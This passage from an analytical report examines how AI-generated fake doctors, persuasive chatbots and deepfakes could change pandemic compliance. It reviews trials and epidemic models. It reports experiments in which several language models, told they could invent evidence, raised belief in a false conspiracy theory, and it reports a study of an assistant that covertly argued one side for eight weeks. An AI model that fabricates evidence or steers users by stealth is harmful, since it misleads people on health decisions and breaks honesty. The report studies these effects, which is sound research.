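In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models and told them they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. One company's safeguards can therefore work, but someone who wants a chatbot that spreads falsehoods will choose a model that complies.

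Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. The remaining rise shows that a chatbot can mislead with true facts, as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death did.

Some effects were larger when the chatbot argued against a false theory than when it argued for one. When it argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case in favour. People whom a chatbot misleads may therefore spread the falsehood less than their change in belief suggests.

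Correction also worked: after a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew what the first chatbot had said. In a pandemic, a health agency would rarely know who had talked to a chatbot that made false claims, or what it had told them.

Findings about conspiracy theories are only a rough guide to how people respond to medical advice, but people do seem to find chatbots somewhat credible on health. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people, many of them students, read the same short texts in different formats. They rated false claims, such as that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no drugs, as more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article.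 A discussion forum also raised credibility, so part of the effect may come from the conversational format rather than from trust in AI.

### Getting people into the conversation

These experiments paid people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant for 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

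The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to create openings for it. Those who did encounter it changed their opinions little, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. They were also somewhat more likely to find the assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it.

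In a pandemic, people would ask chatbots about the disease far more often than Americans ask about basic income, so chances to persuade them would be less rare. The seller behind Hale could also have a chatbot answer the account's messages. But it would reach only people who wrote to the account, probably a small fraction of the 1.2 million who saw the video, and many of those who wrote would already be interested in what he sells.

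A short warning can also make chatbots less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political views by 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would take did not reduce it further. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, a plain AI label on a written argument made no significant difference.

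This is hard to reconcile with *Just the Facts*, in which telling people about the AI's aim did not make it less persuasive. One explanation is that the warning also said the AI might be biased or wrong. Another is that political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, while most conspiracy theories can be refuted with evidence. Nobody knows which result would hold for vaccines. A warning that halved every chatbot's influence would also make the health ministry's chatbot half as persuasive.

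### Intentions moved more easily than vaccinations

The trials on health decisions tested chatbots that supported official advice. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, or who were unsure whether they had. Some parents talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes, some read their government's official materials for the same length of time, and some saw nothing.

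Immediately afterwards, the official materials had raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the standard chatbot by 0.48, and a more conversational chatbot, limited to three sentences per message, by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official materials still had a detectable effect (0.17), and no group reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw nothing. Parents may not have had time to arrange an appointment within the 45 days, and the trial was slightly smaller than planned.

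*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a larger trial with 7,368 Americans, found much the same immediate pattern. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intention to vaccinate by 9.7 points out of 100 for sons and 7.7 for daughters. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. The differences between the chatbot and the brochure were not statistically significant.

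AI did better in a trial on bowel cancer screening, though again without a clear benefit from conversation. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened. A single AI-written message and a chatbot each raised intention to take a stool test by 13 to 14 points, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. Neither beat the expert material at raising intention to have a colonoscopy, a more invasive test. The chatbot did not do detectably better than the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone completed a test.

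Three other trials found changes in behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave a chatbot for two weeks to parents in a randomly chosen half of 180 Chinese middle-school classes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, offered four monthly chatbot sessions to 187 Hong Kong residents over 65. The sessions were tailored to how ready they were to get a free vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia. Another 187 received standard videos through a chatbot. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, gave South Asian residents of Hong Kong a simple scripted chatbot that sent reminders, helped them find a vaccination centre and book an appointment,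 and connected them to staff.

| Trial and vaccine | Time with the chatbot | Comparison group | Vaccinated: chatbot | Vaccinated: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | One session, at least 3 minutes | Nothing | No detectable gain | – |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | Two weeks' access | Usual care | 1.3% (7.1% with bookings) | 0.1% (1.8% with bookings) |
| Wang and colleagues, pneumococcal | Four monthly sessions | Standard videos | 29.4% | 18.7% |
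| Wong and colleagues, influenza | About nine logins | Waiting list | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, COVID-19 | About nine logins | Waiting list | 2.0% | 0.3% (difference not significant) |

The Chinese result is smaller than it first looks, because only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had received the vaccine, and the rest of those counted had only appointments. Parents' willingness to vaccinate did not differ significantly between the groups (70.9% with the chatbot and 68.1% without), but 49.1% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. The chatbot seems to have prompted already willing parents to act. LSHTM, the London health university whose researchers worked on the trial, notes that cost and limited supply hold back even willing parents in China.

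In the trials that changed behaviour, people had longer or repeated contact with the chatbot, and the two trials in Hong Kong also helped with the practical steps. Wang and colleagues' chatbot told people who were ready to be vaccinated where to get the free vaccine and asked them to record when and where they would go. Results also depend on the comparison, since a chatbot can more easily outperform a waiting list than a well-written leaflet.

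Practical help does not create demand. The Hong Kong trial measured influenza and COVID-19 vaccination in the same people, using the same chatbot. Their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine also rose at first, but almost none of them got one. More than three-quarters had caught COVID-19 in the past year and may have seen little need for the vaccine. The influenza result is also so large and imprecise that planners should expect a much smaller effect from a national programme.

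An official chatbot can nevertheless do something a fake one cannot, which is to book the appointment.

### How much an agency could win back

The Facebook figures suggested that synthetic experts who increased views of sceptical content by a tenth would lower vaccination intention by about 0.2 percentage points across the population. If 30% of adults are hesitant and an official chatbot raises the intention of each hesitant user by 8 points, close to the GPT-4 Turbo result, it would need to reach about 8% of all adults to cancel that loss, or 4 million people in Hale's country of 50 million. This assumes that a point on the GPT-4 Turbo scale equals a percentage point of intention, and that hesitant people are as likely to use the chatbot as everyone else.

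If half the effect faded before people could get the vaccine, the chatbot would need to reach 17% of adults to offset the loss. If the same people would otherwise have read an official leaflet, the chatbot would add only about 2 points and would need to reach a third of adults. If it reached 2% to 4% of adults, which is a guess, it would offset a quarter to a half of the loss before any fading, so the realistic offset is probably well under half. More fakes would make that share smaller.

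The estimate of how many people a chatbot would reach is the weakest part of the calculation. In the Chinese trial, 81% of parents used the chatbot, but their children's teachers had recruited them. In the three-country HPV trial, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups began the session but did not give a final answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Parents who dropped out of the trial were slightly more hesitant on average. People who distrust the health ministry may not open its chatbot.

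Chatbots may help health agencies reach people who distrust them. In the bowel cancer trial, the chatbot had a larger effect on people with low trust in the CDC, although this finding was exploratory. The researchers introduced it as an AI system, and a government logo might remove that advantage. Agencies might avoid this problem by helping ordinary people reply to sceptical posts themselves. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, studied 550 social media users and gave some of them AI help with writing replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. Those who had help rated their replies as more effective than people writing alone rated theirs, but they were no more willing to post them.

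AI can also draft static messages, which people can read without starting a chat. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025), 60 Chinese students found GPT-4's messages more persuasive than human-written ones on side effects and stigma, but less persuasive on how convenient vaccination is. Convenience is the subject local staff know best. For example, they know which clinic is open on Saturday.

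*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) notes that the WHO launched S.A.R.A.H., a health assistant based on ChatGPT, in 2024. It also cites an evaluation in which only 14% of chatbot answers about quitting smoking mentioned prescription medicines, so an answer can be harmless and still leave out the most useful advice. Outright errors seem rarer than omissions. In the trial of 7,368 Americans, an automated fact-check found 0.4% of the AI's claims medically inaccurate. At ten claims per conversation, about one conversation in 25 would contain an error.

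Agencies also need money and political support. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a trial of an animated HPV adviser that planned to recruit 875 pairs of parents and adolescents and track actual vaccination. The US National Institutes of Health ended the trial's grant after five months, when the researchers had recruited 50 pairs. The agency's cancer institute has given a University of Maryland team $2.8 million for an HPV chatbot, so such funding has not disappeared. But a government hostile to a vaccine could withhold it when a chatbot was most needed.

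A chatbot can answer within seconds, but *Just the Facts* suggests that it needs facts to persuade, and few are available in the first weeks of an outbreak. A dishonest chatbot can make up claims instead. When three of the newer models in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments argued for the false side, fact-checks rated between 41% and 89% of their claims false, but belief still rose.

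## Whether fakes make people distrust genuine health advice

Fakes can also lower compliance among people who never believed them. Someone who reads that "Dr Martin Hale" does not exist may start to doubt a real specialist who asks people with a cough to stay at home, and may then go to work with a cough.

This loss of trust is t in the formula for the change in compliance. Researchers have tested whether fakes make people less sure of what they see and whether that doubt spreads to genuine content. Hardly anyone has tested whether such doubt changes what people do in an epidemic, so the evidence for that effect comes mostly from comparing places with higher and lower trust.

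### Trust and infection rates

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*) compared estimated infections per person across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for conditions such as altitude, income and season. Among the 28 indicators it tested, trust in government and trust in other people were associated with lower infection rates, but official pandemic-preparedness scores were not. If the link is causal, and people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as people in Denmark did, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the figure is 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%).

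The researchers acknowledge that the link may not be causal. Low trust between people correlated closely with income inequality and corruption, and the researchers tested each indicator separately, so some of the apparent effect of trust may come from inequality or bad government. Some of the trust surveys date from as late as 2021, so governments that kept infections low may have earned trust by doing so. National averages also cannot show whether the people who trusted less were the ones who caught the virus.

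Other evidence deals with some of these problems. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018, before anyone could judge how a government had handled the virus, and found that higher social trust went with fewer deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also cite surveys of individuals from the 2009 influenza pandemic, in which people in Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland who trusted the authorities more were more likely to follow recommendations such as washing their hands and getting vaccinated.

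It is less clear how trust reduced infections. Among richer countries, higher trust was linked to higher vaccination, but the researchers reported that only lower corruption was clearly linked to reduced travel. Yet higher trust was already linked to fewer infections by October 2020, before any vaccine was widely available.

The kind of trust also matters for this forecast. The largest estimate, 40.3%, comes from a survey question about whether most people can be trusted. A fake doctor seems unlikely to change what viewers think of their neighbours. However, *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, doubting whether other commenters were real people. Trust in science, which a fake doctor might damage more directly, had no significant association with infections. The estimates also come from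 comparing societies whose levels of trust probably developed over decades, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a drop of a few points in one year.

### What a single deepfake does to trust

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Two groups saw clips of 4 or 26 seconds that did not reveal the video was fake, and a third saw the full video, which did. Participants then answered whether Obama had ever called Trump the name in the video. Overall, 16% said yes and 33% did not know. The clips deceived no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure (35% for the 4-second clip and 37% for the 26-second clip, compared with 27.5% for the full video).

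People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. By making people unsure, the clips lowered trust by 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Their remaining effect was slightly positive, so trust fell by about 0.01 points overall, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so the experiment cannot show how much trust people lose compared with seeing none. It also measured trust in news on social media, not in doctors.

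*Deepfakes are here*, the two researchers' article for general readers, describes a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to careless sharing. Their experiment tested only the start of that spiral. They also accept that viewers might instead become usefully sceptical and question where a claim came from before believing it.

A deepfake of a real official could damage trust in that person more directly. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandals on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged the reputations of the people they depicted, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes another experiment in which the damage occurred even among viewers who realised the video was fake, but mostly faded within a week. A chief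 medical officer might therefore lose some trust for a few days even after her ministry exposed a deepfake of her.

### Warnings and lessons

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed Americans videos, some with a warning above them that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In one experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Some participants saw the real recording and others a deepfake of it. The warning made both groups more inclined to call their video fake, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale for the real recording and 0.5 for the deepfake, and did not help them tell the two apart.

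In the other experiment, 1,925 people saw a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. Of those who saw a warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who saw none. The warning also reduced by 14 points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so people rejected the information as well as the video. These results probably overstate the effect on health advice. The warning appeared right above the clip, and the researchers chose a statement that would surprise people who knew Romney's party, whereas a doctor's advice to stay at home with a cough is unsurprising.

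Teaching people to judge health news can also make them doubt accurate stories. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024) gave some of their 1,200 American participants short tips on spotting misleading health stories. The tips lowered belief in inaccurate cancer headlines by 5.6% and in accurate ones by 7.6%. One tip, to rely on experts rather than amateurs, would be little help against a fake expert. More general tips on false news had little effect on belief in either kind of headline.

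Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that experiments can create some of this scepticism, for instance by showing more false items than true ones. That cannot explain the cancer result, because participants there rated twice as many accurate headlines as inaccurate ones. Some lessons seem to work better. A researcher reported in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes.

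The most reassuring evidence comes from *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), which tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones in the United States and Poland, but none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. General trust in institutions such as the media and science mostly did not change, and in a follow-up survey of the Americans a week later, all the effects had disappeared. People can therefore doubt a particular claim without losing trust in the institution behind it. In a pandemic, though, people might hear such warnings every day for months, which these experiments did not test.

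General suspicion also does not always reduce compliance. The woman in the earlier example sees 20 clips a week that support compliance and 10 that discourage it. If suspicion makes her reject a tenth of each, she rejects two supportive clips and one discouraging one. The Korean list of popular health videos had 24 fake experts and six real ones, so rejecting a tenth of each would remove, on average, 2.4 fake experts and 0.6 real ones. Suspicion therefore does the most harm where most of the advice is genuine, as on a health ministry's own channel.

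### Calling real evidence fake

A liar's dividend requires someone to claim that genuine evidence is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on such claims with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal from a text or a video. Some then read a false statement in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation or a deepfake.

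A politician's false claim reduced opposition when the scandal was reported in writing. In one experiment, 44% of people who read only about the scandal opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false claim. The claim also won some support from voters of the other party. When the scandal was shown on video, only one of four tests found a benefit, for a politician who blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was strong. The false claims did not lower trust in the media, but trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among participants who had read no such claim.

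The failure of false deepfake claims to discredit real videos should reassure health ministries, but this finding may be out of date. The two video experiments took place in February 2021 and November 2022, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first to 8% in the second. Convincing fakes have since become common and cheap to make, so the claim that a video is AI-generated is now often true.

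Someone who falsely calls a genuine health video fake would also usually have less authority to do so than a politician denying a video of himself. A politician should know whether he made a remark. A campaigner who says that the ministry's lung specialist is AI-generated does not have that knowledge, and the ministry can have the specialist answer questions at a press conference. But Schiff and colleagues point out that if people do not believe false denials of a video, they may not believe true ones either. A doctor whom scammers impersonate could therefore deny the fake and still be suspected.

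Sudan's civil war offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed about 100 of the most-liked comments on each of two posts on X. One post shared an AI-generated recording of the army's leader, and 82.1% of the comments expressed distrust. Few comments mentioned AI, and more attacked the poster or disputed his account of events. In the other post, a politician claimed that a genuine recording of him was AI-generated. Only 1.9% of the comments accepted this, and 91.4% expressed distrust. Many argued that AI could not have produced the recording's insider jokes and overlapping voices.

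People were more receptive when they wanted the claim to be true. Early in the war, supporters of the army said that the commander of the rival force was dead and that footage of him was AI-generated. In a survey Mohamed cites, Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, asked 378 people who had since seen a video of him whether it was real, and 47.4% doubted it or were unsure. The comments are a weak measure of belief, because people who comment are often more political than those who only read, and Mohamed had to interpret what they meant. But they suggest that whether people accept a claim that something is fake depends largely on their existing loyalties. If so, many people who dismiss a ministry's video as AI would have ignored its advice anyway.

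### Turning to a doctor they know

Fakes might instead drive people back to sources they know. Someone who no longer trusts doctors on a screen may ask their own doctor, and if that doctor supports the official advice, as most Czech doctors did in 2021, compliance could rise. In the survey by Lyons and colleagues, in late 2023, Americans felt more warmly towards doctors than towards the media, rating doctors 61 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 for the news media and 39 for social media. But the survey measured feelings about doctors in general, and only once, so it does not show that fakes make anyone more likely to see one.

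*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people rate AI-written content lower in settings where they believe some of the content comes from AI and some from humans. Patients in a consulting room don't expect such a mix, so the effect shouldn't reduce their trust in a family doctor's advice. But if a ministry's channel mixed AI presenters with real doctors, viewers might start to doubt the real ones. Any such loss of trust should count against g, the gain from the ministry's own use of synthetic media.

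Many people do not have a doctor they can ask quickly, especially in the first weeks of an outbreak, when clinics are busiest, so they may ask a chatbot instead. According to DeVerna and colleagues, about a third of American adults were using AI for health information or advice by March 2026, and 65% of those users said wanting a quick answer was a major reason. The effect on compliance would then depend on whether the chatbot gave accurate advice.

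### When official bodies disagree

Going back to an official source helps less when official sources contradict one another. In May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the agency on vaccines. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, recommended the COVID-19 vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. In January 2026 the CDC shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for every child, while the academy kept to a longer one.

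Watermarks and deepfake detectors can't help a parent choose between two conflicting sets of official advice, because both are genuine. The disagreement also makes fake doctors harder to recognise, since a fake doctor can support either side and cite a real authority. When all the official bodies agree, a doctor who contradicts them stands out, and a parent can check the claim on a government website.

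A public dispute between the government and the country's paediatricians could lower vaccination, judging by the Czech trial by Bartoš and colleagues, in which learning that most doctors trusted the vaccines raised it. The dispute gives parents the opposite message, and it comes from real institutions with far more authority than a fake doctor on TikTok. Bollyky and colleagues similarly suspect that some countries with low trust in government reduced compliance during COVID-19 by promoting politicians over public health experts.

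The dispute also makes compliance harder to define. An American parent who declines a COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy one-year-old may be following the CDC's advice and ignoring the academy's. Any forecast for the United States therefore has to specify whose advice it measures compliance with.

Polls on trust in the CDC cannot show how much AI has damaged that trust. If a poll finds that Americans trust the agency less than in 2024, the changes in its advice are a more obvious explanation than AI-generated doctors. The average can also hide opposite trends, since people who dislike the new guidance may lose trust while people who disliked the old guidance gain it. Researchers could learn more by tracking trust in countries where official advice has stayed the same and AI-generated doctors have become common.

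### How much distrust would exist without AI

People doubted accurate information before they had heard of deepfakes. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pooled results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who rated true news as much more accurate than false news but were slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones (d = 0.32). The low trust in the media that Schiff and colleagues recorded also predates ChatGPT. *Distrust, misinformation have fuelled disease outbreaks around the world this year* (Seale, Middleton and Islam, 2026) links distrust to that year's outbreaks of Ebola, hantavirus and diphtheria, but distrust had also hampered Ebola responses long before generative AI.

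The distrust that AI adds must therefore be a fraction of the total, and earlier results give a rough idea of its size. Before the 2020 holidays, videos by real doctors reduced travel by about 1 percentage point. If an extra 10% of viewers had thought those doctors were fake, as happened with the Romney clip, and had ignored them, the campaign's effect would have been about 0.1 percentage points smaller.

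Official advice as a whole has a much larger effect than one set of videos. If it raises vaccination by 20 points (a guess) and an extra 10% of people stopped believing any of it, vaccination would fall by 2 points. For that to happen, their doubt would have to spread from videos to letters, broadcasters and their own doctors, and last for months. Hoes and colleagues found that doubt did not usually spread to institutions and, among Americans, did not last a week, so t is more likely to be close to 0.1 points than to 2. Synthetic experts who increased views of sceptical content by a tenth would lower vaccination intention by about 0.2 points, and about half of that would carry over into behaviour, so even a t of 0.1 points would be about as large as their direct effect.

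## How lost compliance becomes infections and deaths

A fall in compliance of a few tenths of a percentage point may cause a handful of extra infections or a great many, depending mainly on how close the epidemic is to the point where it switches from shrinking to growing.

### Near the threshold and far from it

A simple formula connects compliance to the effective reproduction number:

Rt = R0 × (1 − c × e)

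R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune and nobody took precautions. Compliance, c, is the share of people who follow a measure, and e is the share of transmission the measure blocks among those who do.

If a virus has an R0 of 2.5 and a measure blocks 80% of transmission when people follow it, 75% compliance stops 60% of all transmission (0.75 × 0.8) and brings Rt to exactly 1.00. Each case then infects one other person on average, so the number of new cases stays level. At 74.7% compliance, Rt is about 1.006, and after 20 generations, or rounds of infection, there are about 13% more new cases per generation than at the start. At 72% compliance, Rt is 1.06, and after 20 generations there are about 3.2 times as many new cases per generation as at the start.

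Now suppose that only 40% comply. Rt is 1.70, and a three-point fall to 37% raises it to 1.76.

| Compliance | Rt | Share of people who eventually catch the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 | Close to 0 |
| 74.7% | 1.006 | 1% |
| 72% | 1.06 | 11% |
| 40% | 1.70 | 69% |
| 37% | 1.76 | 72% |

The shares in the last column hold if everyone mixes evenly, compliance never changes and the epidemic runs until it dies out. In a country of 50 million, losing three points of compliance adds about 5.5 million infections near the threshold and about 1.3 million far from it.

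The three-point drop in compliance raises Rt by 0.06 in both cases. Where Rt is already 1.70, though, the virus reaches most people anyway, so many of those a non-complier infects would soon have caught it from someone else. Where Rt is 1.00, a small outbreak would have stayed small, so nearly all the extra infections would otherwise not have happened.

In a real pandemic, compliance would change over 20 generations. When cases triple, frightened people go out less and governments tighten the rules, which pushes Rt back down. This reaction can hold Rt near 1 for months, so a real pandemic may spend a long time in the sensitive part of the table. Some of the harm from lost compliance may also come from longer closures, which infection counts don't include.

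The effect of each lost point on Rt also depends on e. With an R0 of 2.5 and an e of 0.8, each lost percentage point of compliance raises Rt by 0.02. If a new variant cut a vaccine's effect on transmission to 0.3, each lost point would raise Rt by only 0.0075. Refusing that vaccine would barely change the epidemic but could still endanger the person refusing, because a vaccine that blocks little transmission may still prevent most deaths.

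### What antivaccine tweets did in 2021

The losses in the table are hypothetical, but Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) tried to measure a real one. They estimated how many vaccinations Americans refused between February and August 2021 because of antivaccine posts on Twitter, and how many cases and deaths resulted.

The textbook compartmental model sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and uses equations to move them between groups. The adapted version adds a vaccinated group and splits susceptible people into those willing to get vaccinated and those unwilling. Both susceptible groups can catch the virus, but only the willing can get vaccinated. Willing people become unwilling at a rate with two parts. One part rises with their county's exposure to antivaccine tweets, and the other covers every other cause.

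The researchers had no data on who saw which tweet, so they estimated exposure from retweets. For each county, they averaged the antivaccine tweet counts of all counties, weighted by how often its users retweeted each county's COVID-19 posts, and divided the result by its population. For example, a county of 100,000 people might produce 40 antivaccine tweets and its neighbour 400. If three-quarters of the county's retweets were of the neighbour's posts and the rest were of its own, the weighted average would be 310 tweets, or 0.0031 per person. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples found 2.2 million antivaccine tweets among the 26 million that the researchers could place in a county.

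*Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026) fitted a model to each county's cases and vaccinations and found that higher exposure to antivaccine tweets predicted more vaccine refusal. It estimates about 14,000 refusals, at least 545 extra cases and 8 extra deaths. The 2024 version of the paper gave figures roughly fifty times as high, with 750,000 refusals, at least 29,000 extra cases and 430 extra deaths. Reviewers found that it had not expressed the effect per head of each county's population, and the published version corrects this.

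The corrected estimate of 14,000 people is also open to doubt. In a simulation run as a check, removing exposure in every county led 980,000 more people to get vaccinated. A revised draft that already contained the corrected estimate still reported this result and described the two as compatible, although one is 70 times the other. Either the simulation needs correcting too or the main estimate is now too low. The code is public, so this could be checked. Until then, the study leaves a range from 0.004% to 0.3% of the US population. Allen, Watts and Rand's rough estimate for Facebook is higher, at up to 3 million people.

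The researchers multiplied the number of refusals by the case and death rates among unvaccinated Americans. They estimated that in those six months, 3,870 of every 100,000 became recorded cases and 57 died. For 14,086 refusals, these rates give 545 cases and 8 deaths. At the same rates, preventing 6,000 vaccinations, as the invented "Dr Martin Hale" did, would lead to about 230 cases and three deaths.

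These numbers are minimums because they leave out people the refusers infected. If Rt stays constant below 1, each extra case starts a chain that averages 1 ÷ (1 − Rt) cases, counting the first. That is two cases when Rt is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Vaccinating some people also protects the unvaccinated, so comparing infection rates between the two groups understates the benefit of vaccination. *Quantifying the direct and indirect impact of COVID-19 vaccination* (2025), a study of the Australian state of Victoria, modeled this indirect protection to estimate how many people would have caught the virus without a vaccine.

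### Whether the tweets caused the refusals

Counties with more exposure might have vaccinated fewer people for other reasons. The model therefore gives each county its own starting level of unwillingness and lets unwillingness grow nationally for reasons other than tweets. The calculation also allows for hesitant people seeking out antivaccine posts. Bollenbacher and colleagues found that retweet links between counties did not match the pattern of Facebook friendships, which makes it less likely that Twitter exposure was a proxy for Facebook exposure. When they randomly shuffled the exposure figures among counties, the effect disappeared.

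The shuffling shows that the geographical pattern was not due to chance, but it does not show that tweets caused it. Suppose that in the summer of 2021 politicians and radio hosts in some counties turned against the vaccine, and that users there mostly retweeted people in counties where the same was happening. Vaccination would fall as exposure rose, even if no tweet changed anyone's mind, and shuffling would break that pattern too. The model cannot account for such a change because it makes the same allowance for other causes in every county.

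The researchers also assume that exposure was unrelated to how easily people could get a vaccine. That may be wrong if, for example, rural counties had both fewer clinics and closer ties to antivaccine accounts. Scarce doses and reluctant patients both slow vaccination, and the researchers could not separate the two effects until they gave the model an approximate vaccination rate to start from. In the model, unwilling people never become willing again, although many hesitant Americans got vaccinated that year.

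### Misinformed people on a contact network

Menczer also worked on *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024), which examines how misinformed people could harm everyone else. The paper assumes that misinformed people take no precautions and calculates the most damage that could follow, without estimating how many people tweets had persuaded.

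Their model has two networks. The first links about 2 million American Twitter users by their retweets and determines who is misinformed. Users count as misinformed if they shared a link to a low-credibility site or are connected to at least a set number of users who did. The researchers varied that number from one to 20. The second network carries the virus among 20 million simulated people in 341 counties. Mobile phone data determine how often people from different counties meet, voting records determine the mix of Republicans and Democrats, and each person has 25 contacts on average, as before the pandemic.

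In the worst case, one misinformed connection is enough to misinform a person, while in the best case it takes 20. Infections peaked six times as high in the worst case and about two weeks earlier. An extra 14% of the population also caught the virus, which would be nearly 47 million Americans.

These figures are upper limits. The simulations set the probability of transmission at 1% for an ordinary person and 100% for a misinformed one, but even a vaccine that prevents 93% of cases reduces the risk only about 14-fold. In the experiments by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, one false headline did not measurably lower people's intention to get vaccinated, let alone persuade them to drop every precaution. The comparison also concerns how easily people become misinformed, so its best case still includes everyone who shared links to low-credibility sites.

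A simpler version of the model, with less extreme assumptions about behaviour, shows how misinformation also harms people who follow the advice. In it, half the population is misinformed and three times as likely to catch the virus from a given level of infection around them. The epidemic peaks on day 22 instead of day 60. If the model runs until the epidemic ends, about 72% of the careful half catch the virus, compared with 58% if everyone had been careful.

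*COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy and Information Diffusion* (Taghizadeh Naderi, Asgary and colleagues, 2021) uses Canadian data to model an earlier step, how messages change the decision to get vaccinated. Each simulated person counts the positive and negative messages they receive, and a believer becomes hesitant when the positive share falls below a threshold. The effect of synthetic videos therefore depends heavily on which videos they displace. The woman in the earlier example saw 20 supportive clips and 10 discouraging ones a week, so two-thirds were positive. If synthetic clips replaced all kinds in proportion, the positive share would fall to 53%. If they replaced real doctors' clips first, it would fall to 47%. With a threshold of 50%, only the second change would make her hesitant. Real people probably do not switch so sharply, but some may be close enough to changing their minds for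 a small shift to matter.

### Where the refusers live

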